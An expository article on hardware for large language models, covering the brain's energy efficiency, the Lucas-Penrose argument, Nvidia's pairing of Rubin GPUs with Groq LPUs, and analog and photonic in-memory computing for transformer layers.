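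Such learning fits the weights to the quirks of one chip. A copy of them works less well on another chip, a drawback researchers call mortal computation. Digital weights can be copied exactly, so a million machines can share what one has learned. For a system that needs knowledge of many fields, losing this ability to share could outweigh the benefit of more efficient learning.

### What the brain's efficiency implies

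The brain shows that hardware matters, since it runs a general intelligence on about 20 watts. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, argues that biological intelligence is about a million times more energy-efficient than AI and about 100,000 times more data-efficient. Ganguli suspects that digital computation itself causes the energy gap, because digital machines use energy at every step to flip bits quickly and reliably. In the brain, synapses often fail and neurons take milliseconds where a GPU takes nanoseconds, but the overall result is good enough for survival. Ganguli therefore wants to replace digital chips with slow, noisy analog parts that are reliable only as a whole.

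The figure of six orders of magnitude compares the brain's power use, 20 watts, with the tens of megawatts that it can take to train an LLM. The gap in total energy is smaller, because a training run lasts months while growing up takes decades. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. A 100-day training run at 20 megawatts uses 48,000 megawatt-hours, about four orders of magnitude more, and millions of people can then share the trained model.

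For the running of a finished model, the gap may even have reversed. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by the normal rate of speech and gets 6 joules per word. Twelve LLMs on recent Nvidia GPUs used less than that in public benchmarks. (The brain also sees, hears and runs a body on the same 6 joules, and a word from one speaker may be worth more than a word from another.)

Batching makes these LLMs efficient. The energy per token is roughly m + k/b, where m is the energy used to process the token itself, k is the energy used to load the weights, and b is the number of requests the machine handles together. Larger batches save energy but make each user wait longer. The brain doesn't need batching, so its advantage is clearest where a single machine must react quickly.

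Comparisons by arithmetic are even less reliable. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, a range that the best AI chips have begun to reach. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) gives about 40,000 trillion operations per joule, at least a thousand times Olin-Ammentorp's estimate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude ahead of digital AI hardware. The estimates differ so much largely because nobody knows how much arithmetic one synaptic event is equivalent to.

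Even a large efficiency gap between brains and computers would not show that the hardware causes it. Some of the brain's advantage could equally come from the algorithm it runs. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) measured several models on several machines and found that efficiency varied more between models than between machines. GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 differed by four orders of magnitude. All the machines were digital, however, so a good analog one might still do far better.

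That is even more likely for data. Developers train LLMs on about ten trillion words, while a person encounters about a hundred million. An ideal analog chip that followed the same learning rule as a GPU would need the same ten trillion words. Ganguli's explanations for the gap mostly concern teaching and learning: children get their lessons in a sensible order, run experiments and choose what to look at next. He also mentions brain structure that evolution has kept for 500 million years, which engineers could imitate in software. Cheaper hardware might help indirectly, by making it affordable to use a learning method that needs less data but more computation.

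Much the same is true of robustness, the third advantage Ganguli lists. Changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a classifier mistake one object for another. A classifier with the same weights would make the same mistake on an ideal analog chip.

Controlling a body is a better argument for special hardware, because physical events limit how long a machine has to react, as with the falling glass. Even so, a robot could leave its reflexes to a small, fast network and use a large model only for planning. Much of what general AI would have to master is also desk work, where an answer in ten seconds is usually as good as one in ten milliseconds. Fast, low-power chips may therefore be essential for capable robots but not for general AI. Neuromorphic chips are the main attempt to build such hardware.

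### Penrose's objection

The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the assumption behind all of this, that computation is enough for understanding. His argument starts from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that for any set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic, if a program can apply the rules and they cover enough arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that in effect means "these rules cannot prove G." If the rules are consistent, they can't prove G, so G is true.

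The philosopher John Lucas applied this to minds in 1961. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that he treated a machine that produces theorems as equivalent to such a set of rules. He argued that for any machine offered as a model of a mathematician, there is a sentence that the machine cannot prove but the mathematician can see to be true, so the mathematician is not that machine or any other. Penrose developed the argument further, and critics of AI still use it, as in Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025).

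The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the rules are consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this too. To know that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent. Nobody is in a position to know this about rules as complicated as those of a human mind, and people sometimes believe contradictory things.

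Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds another of Penrose's arguments much more interesting. Penrose assumes that I know my mathematical reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood, and that I also know I am a particular formal system. He derives a contradiction and concludes that I am not such a system. Chalmers replies that the problem is the assumption that I know my own reasoning is sound, which leads to a contradiction whether or not I am a machine.

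Recent mathematics also makes the objection less pressing. According to Infobae, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs in November 2026 that VP differs from VNP, which mathematicians regard as a step towards settling P versus NP. Aaronson now assumes that such proofs are correct unless he hears otherwise, because the laboratories back them with certificates from Lean, a program that checks proofs. These proofs don't refute Penrose, who claims that no program can capture everything a mathematician could come to know. But for any finite list of theorems, some program can prove them all. His argument therefore doesn't identify a particular piece of work that a person could do and every machine would fail at, as an objection must if general AI is defined by the work it can do.

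If Penrose is right, mixing technologies will not help. He believes understanding depends on undiscovered physics beyond present quantum theory. Today's quantum processors follow present quantum theory, and a conventional computer can simulate them, however slowly. A system combining GPUs, analog arrays, neuromorphic chips and qubits would then lack understanding for the same reason as a language model on its own.

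## One language model split across unlike digital chips

The mixed systems closest to wide commercial use combine two kinds of digital chip. Both multiply matrices, and either could run a language model alone, but they differ in how much data they can hold and how fast they can read it. In August, Nvidia (2026) announced full production of the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips for fast decode that extends its Vera Rubin GPU racks. Nebius, a cloud company, plans to be the first to offer it. This combination is the clearest commercial case of complementary hardware so far, although outsiders have measured only part of it.

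### Operations per byte

The arithmetic intensity of an LLM, its operations per byte read, depends on how many tokens share each read of the weights. Suppose each weight takes one byte. To process one token, the chip multiplies the weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. If one read of the weights serves b tokens, the intensity is

I = 2b operations per byte

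if we ignore the KV cache. A 10,000-token prompt therefore gives an intensity of 20,000 in prefill, while decode for a single user gives 2.

In the roofline model, a chip's arithmetic and memory limits meet at an intensity equal to its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. The table compares the two racks. The GPU figures come from Nvidia, and those for the LPX, whose chips are called language processing units (LPUs), come from ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026). A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes, and a PFLOPS is a million billion operations per second.

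| | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Groq 3 LPX rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 GPUs | 256 LPUs |
| Memory | 20.7 TB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 PB/s | 40 PB/s |
| Peak arithmetic | 3,600 PFLOPS (4-bit numbers) | 315 PFLOPS (8-bit numbers) |
| Intensity where the limits meet | 2,250 operations per byte | 8 operations per byte |
| Tokens per read of the weights to get there | about 560 | about 4 |

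The last two rows, which follow from the others, show that the GPU rack needs hundreds of tokens per read to keep its arithmetic units busy. A long prompt or a large batch of users can supply them. The LPX rack needs only four tokens per read, so it suits a few users who want quick answers.

The difference comes from where the memory is. An LPU keeps its data in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor chip. SRAM takes up so much space that each LPU holds only 500 MB, while a Rubin GPU has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory in stacks beside the processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Groq 3 LPU and Groq LPX racks join Rubin platform*, the LPU reads its memory at 150 TB/s and the GPU at 22 TB/s.

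### Prefill on one rack, decode on another

The simplest way to use both racks is prefill-decode disaggregation. The GPUs process the whole prompt and build the KV cache. They send the cache to the LPUs once per turn of the conversation, as Nvidia explains, and the LPUs then generate the entire answer using weights kept in their SRAM.

Most of the overhead of linking the chips is the time it takes to move the cache. LLaMA-3 8B needs 131 kilobytes of cache per token, so a 100,000-token conversation has a cache of about 13 GB. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* lists a 400-gigabit Ethernet connection for each tray of 16 LPUs. One such connection would need about 0.26 seconds to carry the cache. This delay is small compared with the time saved on a 5,000-token answer, which takes 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 1.5 seconds at the speed the LPX has reached in tests.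 But a 20-token answer takes only 0.2 seconds at 100 tokens per second, so moving the cache would add more time than the LPUs saved, unless the system spread the transfer over several connections or sent the cache piece by piece during prefill.

Capacity is a bigger problem. A model with 31 billion one-byte weights leaves 97 GB free in an LPX rack. If its cache took as much memory per token as LLaMA-3 8B's, that space would hold about seven conversations of 100,000 tokens, while the GPU rack would have room for more than 1,500.

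### A hand-over in every layer

Attention-feed-forward disaggregation avoids this problem by leaving the cache on the GPUs, which compute attention during decode while the LPUs compute the feed-forward layers. The blogger jianyuh explains in *Nvidia Inference*, a set of reading notes, that the work is divided this way because attention needs the growing cache, whereas a feed-forward layer needs only its fixed weights and the current token's numbers. The MegaScale-Infer and Step-3 papers of 2025 had already proposed splitting decode this way.

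The split suits mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest LLMs. Each feed-forward layer in these models consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The experts hold nearly all the weights. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that feed-forward layers account for 669 billion of the 685 billion parameters of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model. At one byte per parameter, these layers would fill about 1,340 LPUs, or more than five racks.

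Suppose such a model has 40 layers and has just written "Anna paid the driver and thanked". The next token then comes about as follows:

1. A GPU turns "thanked" into a list of numbers, runs the first attention layer on it and adds the token's key and value to the cache.
2. The GPU sends the updated list, known as the token's activations, to the LPU rack.
3. The router picks the experts for this token. The LPUs that hold their weights do the feed-forward calculation, and the combined result goes back to the GPU.
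4. The GPU starts on attention in the second layer, and the exchange repeats until the token has passed through all 40 layers.
5. The software picks "him" as the next token, and the whole process starts again with that word.

The chips can't do the 40 layers at the same time for one user, because each layer needs the result of the one before. Every token therefore makes 40 round trips, or 80 crossings between the racks. (Nvidia puts the exchange at once per full-attention layer, so a model in which only some layers attend to the whole text would need fewer.)

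Each crossing carries a list of 8,000 two-byte numbers, or 16 kilobytes, so the 80 crossings per token carry 1.3 megabytes, about a ten-thousandth of the 13 GB cache. But at 5 microseconds per crossing, the delays add up to 0.4 milliseconds per token, which limits output to 2,500 tokens per second even if both chips compute instantly. At a millisecond per crossing, typical of an ordinary network, the limit would be about 12 tokens per second. Splitting every layer therefore requires a connection with much shorter delays than moving the cache once per turn does.

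Nvidia quotes results for this arrangement at 400 tokens per second per user, or 2.5 milliseconds per token. With 40 layers, each layer has about 62 microseconds for attention, the feed-forward calculation and both crossings.

Waiting also leaves chips idle. If attention takes 20 microseconds on the GPUs, the feed-forward calculation takes 20 on the LPUs, and each crossing takes 10, a single group of users would keep each set of chips busy for only 20 of every 60 microseconds. With three groups, the GPUs can work on one while the LPUs work on another and the third is in transit, so both racks stay busy. Jianyuh calls this ping-pong pipelining. In this example it triples total output, but it doesn't give any user a faster answer.

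The two racks also differ in timing. A compiler schedules every step on the LPUs down to the clock cycle before the program starts, but nobody can predict exactly when data from the GPUs will arrive. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia handles this mismatch by putting an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, between the LPUs and GPUs.

### A small model that guesses ahead

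A third arrangement, speculative decoding, runs two language models. A small one on the LPUs predicts the next few tokens, and a large one on the GPUs checks all the predictions in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. This raises the arithmetic intensity of decode on the GPUs, because they read the large model's weights once for several tokens.

If the software always picks the most probable token, it keeps the guesses before the first one that differs from the large model's choice, and replaces that one with the large model's choice. The result is the same text the large model would have written alone. If the software instead picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, a somewhat more complicated rule for accepting guesses preserves the large model's probabilities.

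If each of k guesses is right with probability a, independently of the others, one pass of the large model produces on average

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

tokens. With four guesses that are each right 80% of the time, this comes to about 3.4. Suppose a pass takes 10 milliseconds, so that the large model alone writes 100 tokens per second. If the GPUs also run the small model, at 2 milliseconds per guess, the output rises to about 187 tokens per second. If LPUs make each guess in 0.3 milliseconds, it rises to 300. The gain depends heavily on a, so it will be larger for predictable text, such as routine code, than for text full of surprises.

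The racks only have to exchange the guessed tokens and the results of the GPUs' checks on them, so this is the least demanding of the three connections. But the small model needs its own cache, which according to jianyuh can take tens of gigabytes. The FPGAs therefore also give the LPUs access to ordinary memory, up to 256 GB per FPGA.

### When the links become the limit

One Rubin GPU reads a model's 70 GB of weights in about 3.2 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 310 tokens per second without speculative decoding. The same weights fill the memory of 140 LPUs, which together read them in 3.3 microseconds, almost a thousand times faster than the single GPU. A full rack of 72 GPUs, with the weights divided evenly among them, takes about 44 microseconds, so the 140 LPUs read the weights about 13 times faster than the rack.

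Reading the weights in 3.3 microseconds would allow 300,000 tokens per second if nothing else took any time. But chips that share a layer have to exchange results before the next one can start. Peddie, in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, gives the time for each transfer as

transfer time = A + N/B

where A is a fixed delay, N the amount of data and B the bandwidth of the link. For the LPUs, Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a chip-to-chip delay of 350 nanoseconds. Sending 16 kilobytes at the LPU's full link bandwidth of 2.5 TB/s adds less than 20 nanoseconds, so doubling the bandwidth would achieve next to nothing.

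If the 70 GB model has 80 layers and the LPUs combine their results twice in each, the fixed delays alone add 56 microseconds per token. That is 17 times as long as reading the weights takes, and it lowers the limit to about 17,000 tokens per second. This assumes that every exchange takes a single hop and that no calculation overlaps with it. A GPU rack has the same problem. If each of its exchanges took 2 microseconds, an illustrative figure, the exchanges would take 320 microseconds per token and reading the weights 44, so faster memory would help little.

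Nvidia's engineers therefore concentrated on A. Because the compiler has planned every transfer in advance, an LPU doesn't have to compete with other chips for a link, request it or wait for confirmation. It also sends results in 320-byte pieces as soon as each is ready, while still calculating the rest.

The measured speed fits this account. In the Artificial Analysis test, the LPX generated 3,431 tokens per second, or 291 microseconds per token. Holding the model's 31 billion parameters at one byte each would take at least 62 LPUs, which could read them all in 3.3 microseconds. The arithmetic would take less than a microsecond at peak rates. Reading the cache was probably not the main cause either, because the speed was almost the same with a 10,000-token prompt (3,382 tokens per second) as with a 100,000-token prompt. The rest of the time most likely went on links, synchronisation and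 software.

### What the tests show

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ran that test on Gemma 4 31B, an open model. According to Tom's Hardware, the test sent 50 requests, one after another, to a private service not yet open to customers. The next fastest service reached 870 tokens per second, but it was public and shared its machines among many users. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes tests under concurrent load as the standard. The fourfold lead may therefore be due partly to the absence of other users, as well as to the chips.

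The test also can't show that GPUs and LPUs are complementary. The whole of Gemma 4 31B fits in one LPX rack, and the score measures only how fast the system writes its answer, so it would not reflect any contribution GPUs may have made to prefill. The result confirms that LPUs are very fast at decode on a medium-sized model, but it doesn't show how GPUs and LPUs together perform on models with trillions of parameters.

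The evidence for the pair comes from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports a claimed gain of three to five times over Rubin GPUs alone, for a model with two trillion parameters and 400,000 tokens of cached context. Nvidia's own post presents its results for a model of that size as a projection. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia plots tokens per second per watt against tokens per second per user. This is the right kind of comparison because it sets the pair against GPUs on the same power budget. The pair's advantage reaches a factor of five at the highest speeds per user, but GPUs alone produce the most tokens per watt when speed doesn't matter. If the projections hold, the two technologies complement each other when users need fast responses, but not for bulk work.

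Nvidia's best-known claim is much larger, up to 35 times more throughput per megawatt. It applies to models with a trillion parameters, 400,000 tokens of context and 400 tokens per second for each user, and it compares the pair with the GB200 NVL72, a rack of previous-generation Blackwell GPUs. The figure therefore combines the gain from adding LPUs with the gain from newer GPUs, which may well be larger. StorageReview reports that Nvidia claims up to 30 times more throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin without LPUs. That claim uses a different workload and a different Blackwell rack, the GB300, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't isolate the gain from LPUs.

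The same difficulty affects independent modelling. *ArchAgent* (Emani and Manjusha, 2026) used LLM agents to design mixed systems and calculated a 1.93-fold gain over a uniform GPU system with the same power. Part of that gain came from newer GPUs, and the model did not account for moving the KV cache.

### Other companies, the same division of labour

Nvidia's rivals have reached similar designs, which is some evidence that the division suits the computation and doesn't just reflect what Nvidia sells. Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) notes that Cerebras signed a deal with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in the week that Nvidia presented the LPX. A summary on daily.dev describes a similar hybrid system under that deal, combining AWS's Trainium 3 accelerator with Cerebras's WSE-3. In July 2026 Cerebras also agreed to pair its processors with AMD's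 Helios GPUs, using the GPUs for prefill and its own processors for decode.

Cerebras makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. One wafer holds tens of gigabytes of SRAM, so a 70 GB model needs a few wafers instead of 140 LPUs, and much of the data that would otherwise pass between chips stays within a wafer. At the Hot Chips conference in August, Cerebras claimed that its newest system, the CS4, has 43 PB/s of memory bandwidth, 2,000 times that of Nvidia's Rubin chip. As with the 140 LPUs, this compares a very large machine with one GPU. Against a full GPU rack, the ratio is about 27, close to the LPX's 25.

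When two companies build the two halves, splitting prefill from decode is easier than splitting every layer, because the cache crosses once per turn and a fraction of a second's delay is tolerable. Splitting every layer requires a connection that adds only microseconds of delay and software that plans the work of both chips together. Nvidia is better placed to do that because it controls both chips and Dynamo, the program that divides the work between them.

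A pairing can also become obsolete quickly. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip with cheaper memory that was to take over prefill. By March 2026 the company had shifted its focus to the LPX, which helps with decode. A single chip could also combine the two kinds of memory well enough to make a second chip unnecessary. Emani and Manjusha mention one attempt, SambaNova's SN40L, which combines on-chip SRAM with high-bandwidth and ordinary memory.

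### Faster answers from the same model

Splitting a model across chips doesn't change the function it computes, and neither does running it on the ideal analog chip described earlier. Nvidia reports that its engineers and Artificial Analysis both checked the test system and found no loss of precision or quality.

The largest effect is on speed, especially for agents (programs in which an LLM works through a task in many steps, using tools). An agent that takes 200 steps and writes 5,000 tokens in each produces a million tokens. This takes 2.8 hours at 100 tokens per second and less than 5 minutes at 3,431. But Amdahl's law limits the overall gain. If each step also includes 30 seconds of running tests or waiting for a website, the total time falls from about 4.4 hours to 1.7, a speed-up of 2.5 times instead of 34.

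The effect on price is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) gives a target price of $45 per million tokens for the combined system, so the agent's million tokens would cost $45. Nvidia's promise of ten times more revenue is based on estimated prices that assume customers will pay extra for speed. The pair should make fast tokens cheaper than GPUs alone could, but customers who can wait will probably still do best with GPUs. Peddie also thinks that only production use will test the economics and utilisation of these systems.

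When time is short, the extra speed can also improve results on problems where longer reasoning helps. In ten seconds, a model can write about 34,000 tokens at the LPX's measured rate and 1,000 at 100 tokens per second. The slower system would need almost six minutes to write 34,000.

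## Analog and optical hardware for parts of a language model

Even the fastest digital chip for decode has to read each weight out of memory and move it to an arithmetic unit. Analog in-memory computing avoids this transfer by multiplying inside the memory that holds the weights. Photonic computing, which calculates with light, could do arithmetic faster and with less energy. Both suit only some of an LLM's operations, so their developers usually propose combining them with digital chips.

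### Multiplying with resistors

An analog array is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. Each resistor stores a weight as its conductance G, which is how easily it passes current. To multiply a list of numbers by the whole matrix of weights, the chip applies the numbers to the horizontal wires as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through a crossing is the voltage times the conductance, so every resistor does one multiplication. The currents that flow into the same vertical wire add up (Kirchhoff's law), so wire j carries

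Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ Vᵢ

Suppose the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts and the resistors on one vertical wire have conductances of 3 and 1 microsiemens. The wire then carries 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7 microamperes. If the resistors on the next wire have conductances of 2 and 4 microsiemens, that wire carries 0.8 microamperes at the same time. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 would do 16.8 million multiplications at once. Weights can be negative but conductance can't, so designers often give each weight two resistors and subtract one current from the other.

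Engineers have built the adjustable resistors from several kinds of memory, including flash, which the company Mythic used. A 2022 review, *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems*, reports that Mythic's M1076 chip holds up to 80 million weights and uses 3 to 4 watts on typical models. LLaMA-3 8B would need 100 of these chips, so such arrays will have to hold many more weights.

### Multiplying with light

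The basic part of many optical processors is the Mach–Zehnder interferometer. It mixes two beams, delays one of them slightly and mixes them again. Where the waves arrive in step they reinforce each other, and where they arrive out of step they cancel. If the incoming beams have amplitudes a and b, then with suitable settings the outgoing beams are

a cos θ − b sin θ  and  a sin θ + b cos θ

where the delay sets the angle θ. This is a multiplication by a 2 × 2 matrix. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Next for LLMs?*, explain that a mesh of these devices can carry out any unitary matrix, roughly speaking a rotation in many dimensions. A weight matrix usually stretches its input as well as rotating it. Any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a separate stretch of each number and another rotation, so two meshes with a row of attenuators or amplifiers between them are enough.

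A mesh for N beams needs N(N − 1)/2 interferometers, which is 2,016 for 64 beams and 8.4 million for 4,096. In the standard rectangular layout, light passes through about N of them in a row. If each lost 1% of the light, about half would remain after 64 stages and almost none after 4,096. Designers therefore must split large matrices into blocks. They can also use microrings, tiny loops that each filter one colour of light. Many inputs can then share a waveguide, and a detector adds up the light that gets through.

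### Fixed weights and changing keys

Setting a resistor or an interferometer takes time and energy, so the hardware works best when the matrix rarely changes. The weights of a trained LLM meet this condition. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)*, a 2025 review, explains that a chip can program such weights once and then only read them for the model's lifetime. This applies to the feed-forward layers and to the fixed attention matrices that turn each token into a query, a key and a value.

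The rest of attention is harder, because each new token adds a key and a value that the chip has to store. Memory that keeps its contents without power is too slow, uses too much energy per write and wears out too soon for this, according to Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025), in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*. If a model attends to the last 1,024 tokens and writes 100 tokens per second around the clock, each cell of the cache gets a new value about every 10 seconds. That is about three million rewrites a year, while flash cells typically last for 100,000 at best.

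Optical hardware has the same difficulty. Li and colleagues expect that photonic systems could outperform electronic ones by orders of magnitude, but only after breakthroughs in memory, especially for long texts.

### Converters and limited precision

The rest of the computer is digital, so a digital-to-analog converter has to turn each input into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter has to turn each output current back into a number. These converters take up much of the chip's area and power. An array of N × N resistors does N² multiplications for 2N conversions, so larger arrays do more multiplications per conversion, with 32 for N = 64 and 256 for N = 512. But voltage drops along the wires make large arrays less accurate, so Leroux and colleagues limited theirs to 64 × 64.

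Higher precision also uses more energy. The exact sum of 64 products, each of a 4-bit and a 3-bit number, takes 13 bits. Each extra bit at least roughly doubles a converter's energy use, so designers read out fewer bits and accept rounding errors.

Rounding is harder in LLMs because a few of the numbers passed between layers are far larger than the rest. A 7-bit converter has 128 levels. If they cover the range from −50 to 50, neighbouring levels are about 0.8 apart, and a typical value of 0.3 becomes zero. A common remedy is to divide the channel with the large values by some factor and multiply the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) uses 7-bit input converters. It finds the eight channels that most often hold the largest value, then reshapes the inputs. Its results are simulated,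 and for Llama-3-8B the simulation puts only the attention projections of the first six blocks, about 3% of the model's weights, on analog arrays.

### Noise, drift and training for both

A digital chip reads a stored weight of 0.50 as 0.50 every time. An analog one may have stored 0.52, read it as 0.49, and read it as something else a day later. *CiMBA* (2025), which concerns a chip for reading DNA sequences, includes programming noise, rounding by the converters and drift among the errors that its simulations model. In phase-change memory, which stores a weight in how crystalline a material is, conductance falls roughly as

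G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

With ν = 0.05, a value measured after one second would be 43% lower after a day. Multiplying every output by one factor would correct the error if all the devices drifted equally, but they drift at different rates.

Noise-aware training prepares the model for these errors. At each training step, software adds random noise to the weights, computes the model's error with the noisy weights, and then adjusts the clean ones. For a single weight w with noise of standard deviation σ, the average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is approximately

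L(w) + ½σ² L″(w)

where L″ is the curvature of the loss. Training therefore favours values of w around which the loss is flat. If two solutions are equally good without noise but have curvatures of 1 and 100, noise of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss of one and 0.5 to the loss of the other. The noisy phase can be short: for *CiMBA*, researchers trained the network for 29 passes through the data at ordinary precision and only five more with simulated analog errors.

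IBM has led the main attempt to adapt general-purpose LLMs to analog hardware. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) reports that off-the-shelf LLMs perform worse on analog hardware than even digital models with 4-bit precision. After noise-aware training, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B performed about as well under simulated analog noise as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit signals. They also improved more than such digital versions when given extra computation at answering time, which could matter if analog hardware uses little energy per attempt. But the goal was to match a compressed digital model, so even full success would mean equal quality with a hoped-for saving in energy. The same training also made the models easier to run on low-precision digital chips, which compete with analog hardware.

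Larger models tolerate the noise only up to a point. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) trains small extra matrices to compensate for it, which takes fewer resources than retraining every weight. In simulation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.9% without noise on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. It scored 75.3% with 4% noise and 67.7% with 6.7%, the level used in training. A more detailed simulation of phase-change memory gave 76.2%, but this was before the stored weights had time to drift.

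The owner of an analog chip would have to repeat the retraining for each new model, so some researchers look for corrections that need no training, as in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026). Others focus on attention. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines noise-aware training with attention distillation, which teaches the noisy model to reproduce the attention patterns of a clean one.

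### A circuit for attention

Leroux and colleagues avoid the rewriting problem with a different memory. Their gain cells store each number as charge on a capacitor, which a chip can rewrite quickly and almost without wear, and a separate transistor reads the charge without removing it. One set of arrays holds the keys and another the values. For each new token, an attention head (one of several parallel copies of the attention calculation) works as follows:

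1. The circuit writes the token's key and value into the arrays, choosing one of eight voltage levels for each number. After 1,024 tokens it overwrites the oldest entry.
2. The query enters the key array as pulses of up to 15 nanoseconds. Each cell passes a current that depends on its stored voltage for as long as its pulse lasts, and the total charge for each earlier token is that token's score.
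3. Another circuit turns each score into a new pulse. Higher scores give longer pulses, up to a maximum, and negative scores give none.
4. These pulses drive the value array, and a digital counter measures the result to one of 32 levels.

The signal stays analog from step 2 until the final count, so the design needs no conventional analog-to-digital converters. However, it does not compute standard attention. The softmax function would need wiring across the whole array to add up the scores of all the tokens, so the rule in step 3 replaces it. The cells also multiply imperfectly. When Leroux and colleagues moved a model's weights to the simulated cells, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, started at 1,757. Rescaling the signals in each layer reduced it to 21, and further training lowered it further.

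On average across several language tests, the adapted version of GPT-2 answered 41.8% of questions correctly, against 43.0% for the public model. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the adapted version scored 51.7% and the public model 55.1%. A conventional GPT-2 XL that the researchers trained themselves scored 50.2%, so they attribute the gap with the public model to the amount of training. They concede that deeper networks will need new methods. Both models date from 2019 and are weak by current standards.

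One attention step took 65 nanoseconds and 6.1 nanojoules per head in simulations of the analog circuit, which no one had built in full. That is about 100 times faster than measured on an Nvidia H100, with 70,000 times less energy. The energy reduction is rounded to four orders of magnitude in the abstract.

The GPU was also at a disadvantage. In their preprint, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) describe a test with twelve attention heads that generated 1,024 tokens one after another. They fairly left out the work their circuit doesn't do and subtracted the GPU's idle power. But at 16 bits per number, the cache for such a test is at most 3.1 megabytes, which an H100 can read in less than a microsecond. The GPU took about 6.5 microseconds, a hundred times the circuit's 65 nanoseconds, so it probably spent most of that time on the overhead of starting very small jobs. It would do better with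 many conversations at once.

Digital control and routing use about 4 of the 6.1 nanojoules. Even if the analog arrays used no energy, the total would fall only to about 4.3 nanojoules.

Storage time is a more serious problem. The simulated silicon cells lose 63% of their charge in 5 milliseconds. This hardly matters in the simulation, because the twelve layers together take less than a microsecond per token. But at LLaMA-3 8B's limit of 250 tokens per second on a GPU, a key would lose more than half its charge before the next token arrived. A mixed system would need either much faster hardware for the other layers or the oxide-based cells that Leroux and colleagues recommend, which hold charge about a thousand times longer.

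### What cheaper attention is worth

Suppose attention takes 30% of an LLM's energy. Eliminating that energy use would make the whole system 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43 times as efficient. Making attention ten times as efficient would already give a factor of 1.37, so a 70,000-fold improvement would add little more. If extra conversions and transfers used 5% of the original energy, the best possible factor would fall to 1.33.

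Attention's share of the energy varies widely with the length of the text and the number of users. The table estimates this share for decode on LLaMA-3 8B, using bytes read from memory as a stand-in for energy. Each decode step reads the 16 GB of weights once for all the conversations, but it also reads a separate cache for each one.

| Conversations at once | Tokens in each | Cache to read | Cache's share of all bytes | Largest possible gain |
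|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.5 GB | 3% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 128,000 | 16.8 GB | 51% | 2.0 |
| 32 | 4,000 | 16.8 GB | 51% | 2.0 |
| 32 | 128,000 | 537 GB | 97% | 35 |

Analog attention would thus be most valuable for a busy service with long texts, but that service would also need the most analog memory, because in this design the same cells store the data and do the arithmetic. Leroux and colleagues estimate 0.5 square millimetres per GPT-2 head for a window of 1,024 tokens, including digital control. If area grows in proportion to the window and the model's memory needs, a single 128,000-token conversation on LLaMA-3 8B would take about 32,000 square millimetres, or 40 of the largest chips that factories make. Denser cells and stacking could shrink this a great deal, and would have to if the service handled 32 such conversations at once.

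For one user with a short prompt, most of the data moved is weights, so analog arrays for the feed-forward layers and projections would save more than an attention circuit. Those arrays also have limited capacity, which is the biggest problem for the largest models.

### Stacked memory and the lack of chip measurements

Mixture-of-experts models may suit analog memory better than other large models do. A digital chip has to fetch the experts chosen for each token from memory, while an analog chip could keep every expert in place and activate only the arrays it needs. IBM researchers explored this in 2025 with arrays stacked in three dimensions, which fit more weights into the same area. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) credits them with showing that these models scale better on such hardware than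 dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The IBM result comes from simulating both kinds of model on the same hardware, so it helps in choosing a model for a stacked analog chip but doesn't show that such a chip would outperform a GPU.

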